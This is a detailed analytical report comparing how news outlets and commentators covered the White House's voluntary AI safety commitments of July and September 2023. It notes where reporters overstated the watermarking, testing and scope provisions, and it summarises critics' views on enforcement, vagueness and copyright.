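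Counting the critics quoted understates how critical the coverage was, because reporters often stated the commitments' limits themselves. The Associated Press noted the missing auditor, CBS the broad wording and NPR the missing outline, and the Times used the phrase "lowest common denominator", all without attributing these points to a critic. This was good practice, because a reporter who has read the document doesn't need a professor to confirm that it names no auditor, and many readers give more weight to a plain statement of fact than to a campaigner's complaint.

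The early version of the Reuters report said in its third paragraph that the move "is seen as a win" for the Biden administration's effort to regulate AI, although the pledge wasn't regulation. The report did not say who held this view, and it quoted no one who disagreed. The later version kept the sentence. DW, which credited Reuters among its sources, turned the claim into a prediction, writing that the agreement "will be seen as a win".

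Comparisons with Europe could make the pledge look better or worse. Reuters' later version said the United States lagged the European Union, whose lawmakers had agreed draft rules in June that would make systems like ChatGPT disclose AI-made content. Bloomberg Government reported that European officials were also asking companies to police themselves in the meantime, through a non-binding "AI Pact". It cited a White House official's estimate that European rules might take at least two years to affect AI firms. This estimate was the best argument in the day's coverage for a voluntary pledge, because the alternative in July 2023 was to wait for a law.

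### How the Associated Press rewrote its story

News agencies update a story many times a day, and reprints preserve four versions of the Associated Press report. Fortune's is time-stamped 5:42 a.m. and PBS's 12:09 p.m. The broadcaster NTD published one at 4:08 p.m., and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald printed another on 22 July under the same headline. The NTD version needs care because its editors mixed in text from Reuters.

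| | Morning | Midday | Afternoon | 22 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with | Companies have agreed | Companies have agreed | Biden's view of the pledge | Biden's view of the pledge |
| Outside oversight of | "commercial AI systems" | "commercial AI systems" | "commercial AI systems" | "the next generation of AI systems" |
| Critic | Steyer | Steyer | Amba Kak | Amba Kak |
| Scope clause | Absent | Absent | Paragraph 19 of 22 | Paragraph 22 of 28 |

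The most important change is in the second row. In the morning and at midday, O'Brien and Miller wrote that some of the promises called for outside oversight of "commercial AI systems". Any reader would take that phrase to include ChatGPT, but the scope clause excluded existing models. By the next day, the reporters had corrected the second paragraph by changing the phrase to "the next generation of AI systems".

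For a while, the story seems to have contradicted itself. The NTD version says near the end that the pledge "mostly only applies" to models beyond the industry frontier, but its second paragraph still has "commercial AI systems". Apparently the reporters found the scope clause, added a paragraph about it, and only later corrected the sentence near the top. Newspapers and websites that had already taken the morning version would have kept the mistake unless somebody noticed the update.

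Even the corrected version put the explanation in paragraph 22 of 28, after the political background and the concerns of smaller competitors. The second paragraph now included the accurate phrase "the next generation", but that sounds like ordinary forward-looking language. Few readers who stopped there would infer that the companies had promised no outside tests of the systems they were selling. Still, the Associated Press was the only organisation in the table to report the scope clause.

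Steyer had questioned whether companies would keep their commitments. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, instead questioned whether the commitments covered the right issues. She told the Associated Press that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough, and that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would never take on voluntarily because doing so would hurt their business models. Her criticism went deeper than Steyer's, but it left out his simpler point about broken promises.

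Below Kak's complaint, the afternoon version added a paragraph on issues the pledge left out, including jobs, competition, the environmental impact of building models, and the use of copyrighted work to train them. The Associated Press had its own interest in the copyright issue. The Tribune-Herald version ends with a disclosure that OpenAI and the Associated Press had announced a deal the week before to license the agency's archive of news stories. The three earlier reprints don't include the disclosure, though an outlet may have trimmed it from the end.

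The companies' views also got more space. The 22 July version gives Suleyman four paragraphs and quotes Kak once. Suleyman argued that agreeing to let red-teamers try to break the companies' models, and then sharing the methods with other developers, was "a pretty significant commitment". Earlier versions had relied on written statements from a software trade group or from Microsoft, so interviewing an executive who had been in the room improved the reporting. But the most accurate version of the story also gave a signatory the most space to praise the pledge.

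### What other newsrooms changed during the day

The Times also revised its story. It first described the commitments as an "early step" by governments trying to control AI, and later as an "early, tentative step". The added word conveyed doubt that "early" alone did not, but readers still had to reach the paragraph on enforcement to learn what was tentative about the step.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's headline on its reprint of the Times story described tech firms agreeing to safeguards "after pressure from White House". The later Times headline, *Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools* (2023), put the pressure first and attributed it to the president personally. This gave the administration more credit, even as the paper's reporting became warier of what the administration had obtained. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the contrast.

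Both of the other big agencies rewrote their stories to focus on Biden after he spoke. AFP's early version, which The Star published, opened with a White House announcement about watermarks and similar features. The later version, *Biden secures tech safety pledges over 'enormous' AI risks* (Smith, 2023), opened with the president describing the risk and promise of AI to technology leaders. According to its first sentence, those leaders had committed to guarding against "everything from cyber-attacks to fraud". The word "fraud" doesn't occur in the companies' text, although marking fake voices and pictures might make some frauds harder.

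Reuters added remarks by Biden, a quotation from Microsoft and a passage about Europe above its early text, nearly all of which it kept. The additions pushed its one expression of doubt, about how watermarks would show up when people shared content, from the 10th paragraph to the 16th, closer to the part that editors cut. But the second paragraph now included Biden's admission that there was "a lot more work to do", which made the opening more modest than in the morning version.

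The president himself called for laws and oversight, so other reporters who quoted him at greater length also told readers that the pledge was insufficient. But readers could not learn from this that the pledge was unenforceable, since a government can have an enforceable contract and still say it needs more.

### Checking the reports against the text

The clearest factual error concerned watermarks. The fifth promise covers audio and visual content but not text. Reuters reported that the companies would develop a system to watermark "all forms of content, from text, images, audios, to videos", and kept the sentence in the later version of its story. iTnews Asia and the Indian site ThePrint were among the outlets that reprinted it. The Washington Post also listed text among the content to be watermarked.

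DW wrongly listed text among the things the watermarks would cover, then in the next paragraph quoted an unnamed White House official who said the system "applies to audio and visual content". The article did not address the contradiction.

Reuters's mistake of including text mattered because most people associated the new AI with text. A teacher who read the story could reasonably have expected OpenAI to start marking essays written with ChatGPT, which the company had not promised to do. The mistake is understandable, since the White House's fact sheet referred to AI-generated "content" without specifying the type. The Associated Press avoided it in every version of its story. O'Brien and Miller wrote about images in the morning and "images or audio" by the next day.

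The BBC overstated the pledge to publish test results. McCallum wrote in her second paragraph that it would include testing the security of AI "and making the results of those tests public". Companies did promise to publish test results, but only for major new models within scope, and they could withhold some findings on dangerous capabilities, which a reader worried about AI would most want to see.

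McCallum also listed a promise to report on AI's capabilities and limitations "on a regular basis". The commitments set no schedule. They call for a report when a company releases a major new model, so a company that released none for three years would not have to report during that time.

CBS News made a similar mistake in reporting Biden's speech. Biden had said that the companies had "an obligation" to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, which meant testing it and publishing the results. CBS reported that they "have agreed to" do these things. In the White House transcript, Biden sets out three principles behind the commitments, and the introduction to the full text presents the same points as duties. The promises come later in the document, with conditions and exceptions that anyone using the speech as a summary would have missed.

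In the first version of its story, the Post reported that the companies vowed "to allow independent security experts to test their systems" before release. The fact sheet supports most of this, but "allow" suggests that independent experts seek access and the companies grant it. In the full text, each company designs its own testing, "drawing on independent domain experts" for major releases of models within scope. The company picks the experts and decides how much they see.

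The timing is also less definite than the Post implied. The numbered promise on red-teaming doesn't require testing before release. The introduction does describe this as a duty, and the sixth promise mentions tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". The Post's reading was therefore the natural one, although the wording left some leeway for a company that wanted it.

The Associated Press's phrase "third-party oversight" was stronger than the text, which provides for outside testers and for rewards to outsiders who find flaws but gives neither group any authority over a company. The word "oversight" appears only in the introduction, in a list of things that new laws would have to provide.

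Reuters made another error, which drew less attention than the one about watermarks. It reported that the companies had pledged to focus on "ensuring that the technology is free of bias". The companies hadn't promised this, and no one knew how to do it in 2023. Their seventh promise was to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias, which McCallum correctly described as researching the risks. NPR's account was somewhere between the two, reporting that companies "would make a point to avoid" bias and discrimination.

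The scope clause was the most important detail reporters missed. Reuters, the BBC, CBS, NPR and DW all described tests, watermarks or reports without mentioning that these promises applied only to future, more powerful models. Anyone who read one of these stories would have assumed that the pledge covered the chatbots and image generators already in use. The omission changed the meaning of five of the eight promises, whereas adding "text" to the watermarking promise changed only that one.

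Nearly all of these mistakes made the pledge look stronger. Reporters need not have favoured the White House or the companies to make them. Qualifications are the first thing people cut from a summary, and almost every qualification in this document narrowed a promise: "within scope", "audio or visual", "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The fact sheet and Biden's speech had already left out several of these qualifications.

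Few mistakes understated the commitments. The Associated Press at first left audio out of the watermark promise, which made it look slightly narrower. NPR wrote that the announcement offered few details, which was true of deadlines and enforcement but not of the red-teaming section, which listed five areas to test. Most reporters also skipped the promise to protect model weights, perhaps the one most obviously relevant to national security. The Washington Times (2023), however, quoted the fact sheet on weights and connected the promise to a concern Google had raised in a closed meeting with lawmakers, that its work was becoming vulnerable to China.

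Some errors had no effect on how strong the pledge looked. CBS reported that Biden made his announcement after meeting the executives, but at the end of his remarks he told them he would catch up with them later. The Indian newspaper Lokmat Times used almost the same words as the BBC about making test results public, attributed to Biden a quotation that doesn't match the White House transcript, and named only six of the seven companies, leaving out Microsoft.

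## Columns, analysis and specialist coverage in the following days

Writers who covered the pledge over the next ten days had more time to read the document and didn't have to lead with the news. They were harsher than the reporters. A few dismissed the pledge outright, while many called it a step forward but explained why it was a small one. Even with the extra time, not all of them read the document closely. Several of their complaints were about the White House's fact sheet and were already addressed in the full text.

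### Kevin Roose's eight verdicts

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, went through the promises one at a time in *How Do the White House’s A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, whose opening the news digest OODA Loop reprinted. He began by writing that getting these seven companies to agree to anything was progress, because they included bitter rivals with different ideas about how to develop AI. Meta, for example, had released many of its models for anyone to use, while Anthropic was more cautious.

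The table sets his view of each promise beside the relevant part of the full text.

| Promise | Roose's view | What the full text has |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Worth having in public, but existing practice and short on detail | Five areas to test, no method or pass mark |
| Sharing information | A bit vague, and sharing can itself be risky | A forum for common standards |
| Guarding model weights | Straightforward and uncontroversial | Limited access, secure storage, a watch for insiders |
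| Rewarding people who find flaws | Unclear what it meant | Bounties, contests or prizes |
| Marking AI-made content | Interesting, but perhaps not fully achievable | Audio and visual content only |
| Publishing reports | Sensible, with a lot of room for interpretation | A report for each significant new model in scope |
| Research on harm to society | About as fuzzy as a promise can be | Bias, privacy and children, with no budget |
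| AI for public problems | Nobody would object | The same aims, plus education and training |

Roose's best point was about information sharing. If Google's testers found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and fixed it, telling other companies might help them fix their own models, but it might also show a malicious person what to try on a less guarded one. The commitments give no guidance on whether to share such a finding. Roose also wanted the industry to agree on a standard set of safety tests and the government to pay for them, since companies that fund and oversee their own tests have a conflict of interest.

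Overall, he judged the deal "more symbolic than substantive", because nobody could enforce it and many of the promises described precautions the companies already took. He still thought it was a reasonable first step, and that the companies had learned from the mistakes of older technology firms, which avoided Washington until they were in trouble.

Roose used the fact sheet's wording for each promise, which made the commitments seem vaguer in some places and broader in others than they were. He wondered whether a "reporting mechanism" for flaws meant a feedback button or a bounty programme, but the full text specifies bounties, contests or prizes. He also asked how often companies would have to publish reports, which the full text ties to major releases. He discussed the watermarking promise with schoolteachers in mind, but their main worry was essays, and the promise didn't cover text.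 He also treated the promises as applying to the companies' systems in general, when their scope was narrower.

### Nobody could make the companies comply

In *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*, by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the pledge "toothless". He predicted that everything would continue much as before and expected the administration to celebrate the day as a victory. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, also said the commitments lacked teeth, in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023). She suspected that the White House, stymied by a divided Congress, wanted to look as if it was doing something.

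The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, was more polite. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), it thanked the administration for using its authority, noted that the announcement included no way to hold companies accountable, and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. EPIC presented this request, which was close to what Biden had said, as a point of agreement with him.

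The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, made the same criticism in a straight news report. It described Biden as "trumpeting" the promises at a time when his administration wanted to be seen acting, and warned that success depended on the companies' willingness to follow through. It added, correctly, that the pledge did nothing about developers in hostile countries such as Russia and China. But an American law would have had much the same trouble reaching them.

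The critics were right that the text had no enforcement mechanism, though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act. The best reply is that other people can check whether a published promise is kept. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" while binding rules were still on the way.

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought the forum made the pledge more credible. They also saw that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing. The three companies had not broken the pledge, which set no deadline and allowed them to join a different forum, but outsiders could now ask why they were absent. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in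 *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored companies' public conduct against the eight promises.

In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) annotated the White House fact sheet almost line by line. One of them, Tim Fist, raised the problem that the public cannot easily check what happens inside a company. He thought the commitments deserved praise but wanted ways for companies to prove that they had kept them. His main example was security, because a company can have formal protections for its model weights that would not stop a capable thief, and outsiders would probably learn this only after a theft.

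Ee and O'Brien found that the commitments require red-teaming but don't explain how the results should affect a decision to release a model. A company might not have to brief its senior managers on the findings, and outside experts might test an early version that changed before launch. Even if Congress had made the red-teaming commitment law as written, a company could still have released a model that testing had shown to be dangerous.

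### How vague the promises were

Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought many of the promises were vague and called the agreement "virtue signaling". In *The White House AI Guidelines*, which the group published on 27 July, he asked who would do the testing, what information companies would have to share, and who the public reports were for.

Some of Kloczko's questions were weaker than others, because the full text of the commitments lists the areas for testing and the main contents of a report. He also wrote that the watermarking promise excluded AI assistants such as chatbots, but the exclusion covers only their default voices. A chatbot's written answers fall outside the promise because it doesn't cover text.

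In a Forbes column, *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, New York University business school professor Robert Seamans asked which outsiders would do the testing, whether the government would certify them, what criteria would make a product safe, and how long testing would take. The full text of the commitments contains no answers to these questions. It is fairly specific about the subjects to cover but has almost nothing on how well a company has to do, and the charge of vagueness is strongest on that point.

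This was partly excusable. The companies wrote in the commitments that safety evaluation was "an open area of scientific inquiry". Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS researchers, agreed that there was no straightforward way to find all of a system's dangerous capabilities. Any exact pass mark written in July 2023 would have been partly guesswork. But scientific uncertainty doesn't explain why the commitments didn't name an auditor or set a date for a first progress report.

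Bender thought the wording was vague because it reflected what the companies were willing to accept. She told Tech Brew that the government should regulate in the public interest instead of compromising with them. She also objected to one of the more specific passages, the instruction to test whether models could copy themselves, which she thought came from a fantasy about machines taking over. She suggested that Nvidia and IBM, which both signed in September, might have been absent in July partly because they didn't "play that game".

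The commitment on releasing model weights had the loosest wording. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, called this line "a gaping hole". Once weights are public, anyone with the skill can remove a model's safeguards, and he noted that an uncensored version of one variant of Meta's Llama 2 had appeared online a day after its release that month. Fist added that many of the other promises would lose much of their value if companies could publish the weights of their most advanced models.

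The gap was larger than Scharre suggested, because the line he quoted isn't in the full text of the commitments. The third commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights and aims to prevent "unsanctioned release", but doesn't require companies to consider security before releasing weights deliberately. Ee and O'Brien also attributed the line to the commitments, although they read the two documents carefully enough to notice that only one limited watermarking to audio and images. They were not surprised that the commitments didn't address open release, since Meta favoured it and most of the other companies were more reluctant.

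Vague wording also let people read their own fears into the pledge. NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias, quoted phrases such as "broader societal effects" and asked whether they referred to opinions the administration disliked. Dan Schneider of its parent organisation claimed in the site's *Biden Admin Releases Vague Press Release on AI Regulation* (2023) that Biden was using "safety" as a cover for silencing opponents.

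The full text of the commitments gives little support to NewsBusters' accusation. It doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "disinformation", and the watermarking promise is to identify AI-made material, not to remove it. NewsBusters relied on the president's mention of "bias and misinformation" in San Francisco the month before and on a court case about social media. Still, the accusation would have been harder to sustain if the commitments had defined "societal risks".

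### Promises the companies were already keeping

Seamans was sure that all seven companies already tested their products before release. The London law firm Slaughter and May said the same, and added that several companies already published some information about their models but withheld the rest for competition and safety reasons. It doubted that the pledge would force them to reveal more. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, in the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, judged every commitment except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil.

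This criticism is strongest on the eighth promise. Kloczko pointed out that companies had been selling AI as a cure for disease and poverty from the start, so a pledge to work on such problems only repeated their advertising. The criticism is also strong on the promise to protect model weights, at least for companies that kept their models private. Fist noted that training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars, which gave companies a good commercial reason to guard the weights.

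For the rest of the list, "the companies" is too broad a term, because Roose's own examples show that their practices differed considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, which described the steps they had taken to make a model safer, while others relied on academic papers and blog posts. OpenAI had started a bounty programme only that year. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked online within days of its release to researchers. A list that described normal practice at the most careful company could therefore still require changes at another.

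In Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called the pledge a "modest, but necessary, step" and was glad to see the companies agree on norms. Rob Reich of Stanford University welcomed the coordination on baseline standards and thought it a big step forward for governing AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, suggested that the seven companies might set the tone for smaller ones that had not taken part in the White House's conversations.

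A promise to continue an existing practice can also matter, because companies drop good practices when money is short. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that recent cuts to trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, were a reason for scepticism. The cuts are also a reason to want the seventh promise, in which the companies commit to "empowering" those teams. But the text sets no minimum team size, so a company could halve its team and still claim to have kept the promise.

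Seamans, like CNN's reporters, saw outside testing as the new element. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let an outside research group test unreleased models, but companies had not jointly committed to the practice before.

### Whether the pledge favoured large companies

*This week in AI* (2023), a weekly review on the technology site TechCrunch, called the commitments an important step but asked whether the companies had "ulterior motives". OpenAI had reportedly drafted an internal memo supporting a requirement for government licences to develop AI systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators in May that he favoured an agency that could issue and revoke them. TechCrunch's Devin Coldewey compared this support for licensing to a driver "dropping nails on the road behind them in a race".

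OpenAI replied that it wasn't pushing for licences and would support them only for models more powerful than GPT-4. The commitments set a similar threshold in their scope clause but contain no licensing scheme.

The worry about small companies, like Victor Menaldo's objection on NPR, applies more to a future law than to the pledge itself. The full text describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so the companies were helping to draft text that legislators might copy. Nonnecke objected that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". If Congress had kept GPT-4 as a fixed threshold, the rules would have covered more small companies every year as powerful models became cheaper to build. Large companies could have spread the cost of security staff and outside testers over far more customers.

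Fist gave a more charitable explanation for why only seven companies took part. He wrote that they included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. Getting similar promises from everyone who made narrower systems would have been nearly impossible, he argued, because there were so many more of those developers.

Critics on the right disagreed about whether the companies or the government had more power. Denton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Microsoft was "calling the shots", and the article mentioned a fundraiser that the company's chief technology officer had hosted for Biden in June. In the same article, Charles Sauer of the Market Institute, a free-market group, described the government as "strong-arming these companies" and called for a "separation of tech and state". The commitments fit Denton's account better than Sauer's, since they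 contain little that a large AI company would have had to be forced to accept, but they don't show that Microsoft dictated the terms.

### What artists found missing

Art publications asked what the pledge did for their readers, which few general reporters had time to consider. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike that month, partly over AI, and several artists and authors were suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission.

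The illustrator Molly Crabapple told Artnet News that the deal did "nothing to protect creators" and ignored what she considered mass theft. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors, pointed out that three of the seven companies were already being sued over such claims, and that none had committed to disclosing what was in its training data. In Hyperallergic's *Artists Skeptical of US Agreements with AI Companies*, Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association complained that officials had left artists out of the conversation entirely.

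Critics were right that the commitments contain nothing on copyright, consent or payment. The only passage on employment is a promise to support education and training so that workers can "prosper" from AI. On the day of the announcement, Axios listed training data, compensation for creators and jobs among the omissions. Copyright lawsuits may help explain why the commitments don't address copyright, because a company that tells a court its use of copyrighted work is lawful has good reason not to sign a document suggesting otherwise.

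The artists wanted different remedies. Crabapple wanted the Federal Trade Commission to make companies destroy models trained on copyrighted work, a penalty she said the agency had already used against companies that built algorithms on illegally obtained data. The artist Mathew Dryhurst thought a standard way to opt out of training was the most plausible demand, and that European law offered better practical guidance. He doubted the United States would be stricter than Europe while countries competed to attract AI companies.

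Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, gave both publications the most technical criticism. He led the team behind Glaze, a free tool that subtly alters an artwork so that AI models have trouble copying the artist's style. Zhao argued that the commitments were "meaningless" because they were voluntary, and that nobody knew how to make a robust watermark for text or images. He told Artnet News that fragile watermarks could do harm by giving people a false sense of security.

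These two arguments are in tension. If nobody could make a robust watermark, a legal duty to produce one would also have failed, so the goal itself was a problem, not only the fact that it was voluntary. Zhao also made a more practical proposal, that companies be required to report how accurate their marking and detection tools were. A regulator could require this whatever the state of the technology, but the commitments don't include it. Withers agreed that deliberate editing could generally defeat watermarks, but he regretted the exclusion of text, because a promise to cover it might have encouraged companies to explore the problem.

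### A building block or a blocker

Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Much of the disagreement among commentators stems from this question, because those who expected a law to follow could accept weak commitments as a first step.

Recent history supported the pessimists. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) described how bills on online political advertising, privacy and content moderation had died after technology companies promised to regulate themselves. The companies made these promises soon after legislators proposed rules, which made the rules seem unnecessary. Morrison Foerster also thought Congress might be less inclined to hurry if companies were "falling in line on their own".

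The optimists could point to the document's clause on how long the promises would last, which assumed that regulation would replace them but didn't commit the companies to supporting any. Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, the most favourable source in the Daily Caller News Foundation's article, thought they would "at best" give industry and lawmakers time to agree on which rules needed the force of law.

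Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave a different reason for hope. He found the pledge's content "a bit of a mixed bag", but wrote in tweets quoted by Common Dreams that voluntary efforts help show that guardrails aren't "the end of innovation". A company that had tested its models under the pledge and still made money would find it harder to tell Congress that mandatory testing would ruin it.

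Nonnecke's views show how much a writer's conclusion could depend on what the commitments were compared with. On 25 July, Tech Brew quoted her contrasting America's voluntary measures with the comprehensive law that Europe was about to pass. On 31 July, the policy site Tech Policy Press published her article *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023). In it, she acknowledged that it was easy to call the commitments "too weak, too vague, and too late" and mentioned the European law again, but then turned to the state of legislation in the United States.

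The American comparison also gives less reason to fear that the pledge would block a law, because it could block only one that Congress was otherwise likely to pass. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer hoped for a comprehensive framework within months, but Axios called it "incredibly difficult" to get any bipartisan bill to Biden's desk.

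## Coverage of the eight companies added in September 2023

Eight more companies signed the commitments on 12 September 2023, when Congress was still far from passing an AI law. They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, a more varied group than the seven that signed in July. Cohere and Stability AI built generative models, but Nvidia was best known for chips, Scale AI for supplying data to companies such as OpenAI, and Palantir for data analysis.

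Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients hosted the companies' representatives. In its fact sheet, which didn't list Biden among the hosts, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and mentioned the executive order it was drafting. Bruce Reed had used the word "bridge" with CNN in July, and it now appeared in the fact sheet's subheading.

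### A new definition of which models counted

In the full text the White House released in July, the most specific promises, such as red-teaming and public reports, applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released. In the September version, they applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The September wording placed obligations on companies well behind OpenAI, which would have had almost none under the July wording. If Cohere had signed in July and then released a language model that beat all its earlier ones but fell short of GPT-4, it would not have had to conduct a red-teaming exercise, offer a bounty or publish a report. Under the September wording, it would have to do all three. The change closed much of the gap that Tim Fist had complained of in July, at least for the eight companies that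 signed the new version.

The definition probably changed because different kinds of companies were now signing. An official told CNN that July's companies trained large AI systems, while the second round included firms that sold to other businesses or did creative work. Few of these firms were likely to build a model that surpassed GPT-4 soon, so under the old definition most of the commitments would have had little effect on them.

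The new definition also had gaps. It excluded a company's smaller or more specialised models if they were weaker than its best one. The July text had compared new models with "currently released" ones, but the new definition's word "produced" might let a company compare a new model with a strong one it had never released. Neither the September text nor the fact sheet says whether the seven July companies had moved to the new definition.

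Other edits loosened the text. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Testers had to look at dangers such as weapons or self-copying only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". There was also a new sentence about companies having different responsibilities depending on their part in developing AI. Much of this was sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image tools are unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen. The clause about contracts is harder to defend because companies negotiate their own contracts.

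The September document also omitted the July document's introduction, including the stated duty to make products safe before release and the call for new laws and enforcement.

### Who noticed the change

None of the eight news reports compared below mentioned that the text had changed. The Washington Post's report, reposted in full in Blogsia's *Nvidia, Palantir, IBM and more companies join White House AI pledge*, came closest. It cited an administration official as saying that the commitments would apply to "the next system released by each of the companies". This is a fair rough summary of the new definition, and more than most reporters had said about scope in July. But the Post didn't present it as a change, so its readers had no reason to think that the July companies had signed anything different.

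Other writers described the two rounds as alike. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023), The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* and a brief on the trade site CIO Dive all used the word "similar". *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described the new commitments as "mirroring" the old. Even NVIDIA, which had signed the September text, wrote on its blog that it was supporting the eight agreements the administration had released in July. Wang and colleagues compared the two definitions in August 2025.

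The fact sheet probably explains the oversight. In it, the White House described the eight promises much as it had in July, again omitting the clause on scope, so a reporter comparing the two fact sheets would have found little new except the names. Five of the eight reports also stated that companies would test their systems before release. This matches the fact sheet, but the September text no longer contained a sentence requiring such testing.

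### How the reports compare with July's

The most common verb in headlines was "agree" in July and "join" in September. The Post used "join", as did Reuters in Bartz (2023), *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI*, and the government technology site FedScoop in *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. "Join" doesn't suggest a binding bargain in the way "agree" can. It also leaves out what the companies will do, and readers have to remember what happened in July to understand it.

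Some editors chose stronger wording. The Verge used "accord", a word newspapers mostly use for treaties. The Seattle Medium ran CNN's story, by Saenz, under a headline that made the White House the actor, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald ran the New York Times report. Judging by the web address, its headline probably said the companies had "pledged to make AI safe", a result nobody had promised.

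NPR's headline was the vaguest. *These tech giants are at the White House today* (Ordoñez, 2023) described the companies as being there "to talk about the risks of AI", when they had come to announce that they had signed the voluntary commitments.

The table covers the eight reports, using the same questions and definition of a limit as for the July coverage. Several are reprints, which an editor may have shortened or given a new headline.

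| Report | Headline verb | "Voluntary" in headline? | First limit, by paragraph | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, by Bartz | Join | Yes | None | 0 |
| Washington Post, via Blogsia | Join | No | 8: covers each company's next system | 0 |
| NPR, by Ordoñez | Are (at the White House) | No | None | 0 |
| The Verge | Commit | No | 2: no punishment for failure | 0 |
| FedScoop | Join | No | None | 0 |
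| New York Times, via Deccan Herald | Pledge | No | 2: government does not enforce | 1 |
| CNN, by Saenz | Secure | No | None | 0 |
| Axios | Take | No | 3: not legally binding | 0 |

Four of the eight reports mention no limitation of the commitments, whereas in July's table only the BBC's mentioned none. Counting the Post among the other four is generous, because an official supplied the line and the paper didn't treat it as a weakness. Eight reports are too few to support percentages, and only Reuters and NPR appear in both tables.

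Some outlets' coverage improved between July and September, while others' got worse. The New York Times improved most, mentioning that regulators wouldn't enforce the promises in about the eleventh paragraph in July and in the second in September. The Verge was just as prompt, saying that the agreements were voluntary, "so there is no punishment if the companies fail to follow through".

NPR's coverage, by contrast, was less critical in September than in July. Its July story had questioned enforcement in the fourth paragraph and quoted two critical professors. The September story, by Ordoñez, quoted nobody and listed four of the eight promises in the fact sheet's broad terms. He wrote that the pledges "are seen as" a bridge to government action, which made the White House's own description sound like general opinion.

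All eight reports used "voluntary" or "voluntarily" in their first two paragraphs, so people who read past the headline were better informed on this point than the BBC's readers had been in July.

None of the criticism in the eight reports addressed what the companies had signed. The one critic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, told the Times that technology companies had "outsized resources" and that their voices "can't be privileged over civil society". Her complaint, much like Ifeoma Ajunwa's on NPR in July, was about who influences AI rules in general. FedScoop ended its report with unnamed experts who found federal guidance on AI contradictory, but they were discussing two other documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

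### Commitments that "require"

Reuters' first sentence oddly described voluntary commitments as requiring action. Bartz wrote that the companies had signed up to voluntary commitments "governing artificial intelligence", and that the pledge "requires steps" such as putting watermarks on "AI-generated content". The later version in the Cyprus Mail corrects "requires" to "require" but keeps the verb. Neowin's *Nvidia, Adobe, IBM and others promise the White House steps* also described the commitments as requiring companies to act.

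The commitments named nobody who could penalise a company for breaking them, but with "require" and "governing" in the same sentence, a hurried reader could easily have taken the pledge for a set of rules. "Require" can be defended, because a company that joins voluntarily can still take on obligations, and the White House used the same verb in the third promise, which "requires" companies to store model weights securely. Reuters' example also repeated July's mistake of making the watermarks seem to cover text.

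Reuters described the pledge more modestly in September than in July. It had called the pledge a "win" for the administration, but now wrote that it "is seen as a stopgap", because Congress had discussed AI without passing anything significant. As in July, Reuters didn't specify who saw it that way, but "stopgap" was a much better description.

Reports also differed on whose pledge it was. The Cyprus Mail's version of the Reuters story attributes the commitments to Biden in its first sentence but calls them "private commitments backed by the Biden administration" in its last paragraph. The New York Times had described the companies as acting under pressure from Biden in its later July headline, but in September it called the July announcement the start of "an industry-led effort". The paper also left Meta out of its list of July signatories, and a summary by the privacy professionals' association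 IAPP, *Additional companies join White House AI pledge* (2023), repeated the omission.

### Fifteen companies

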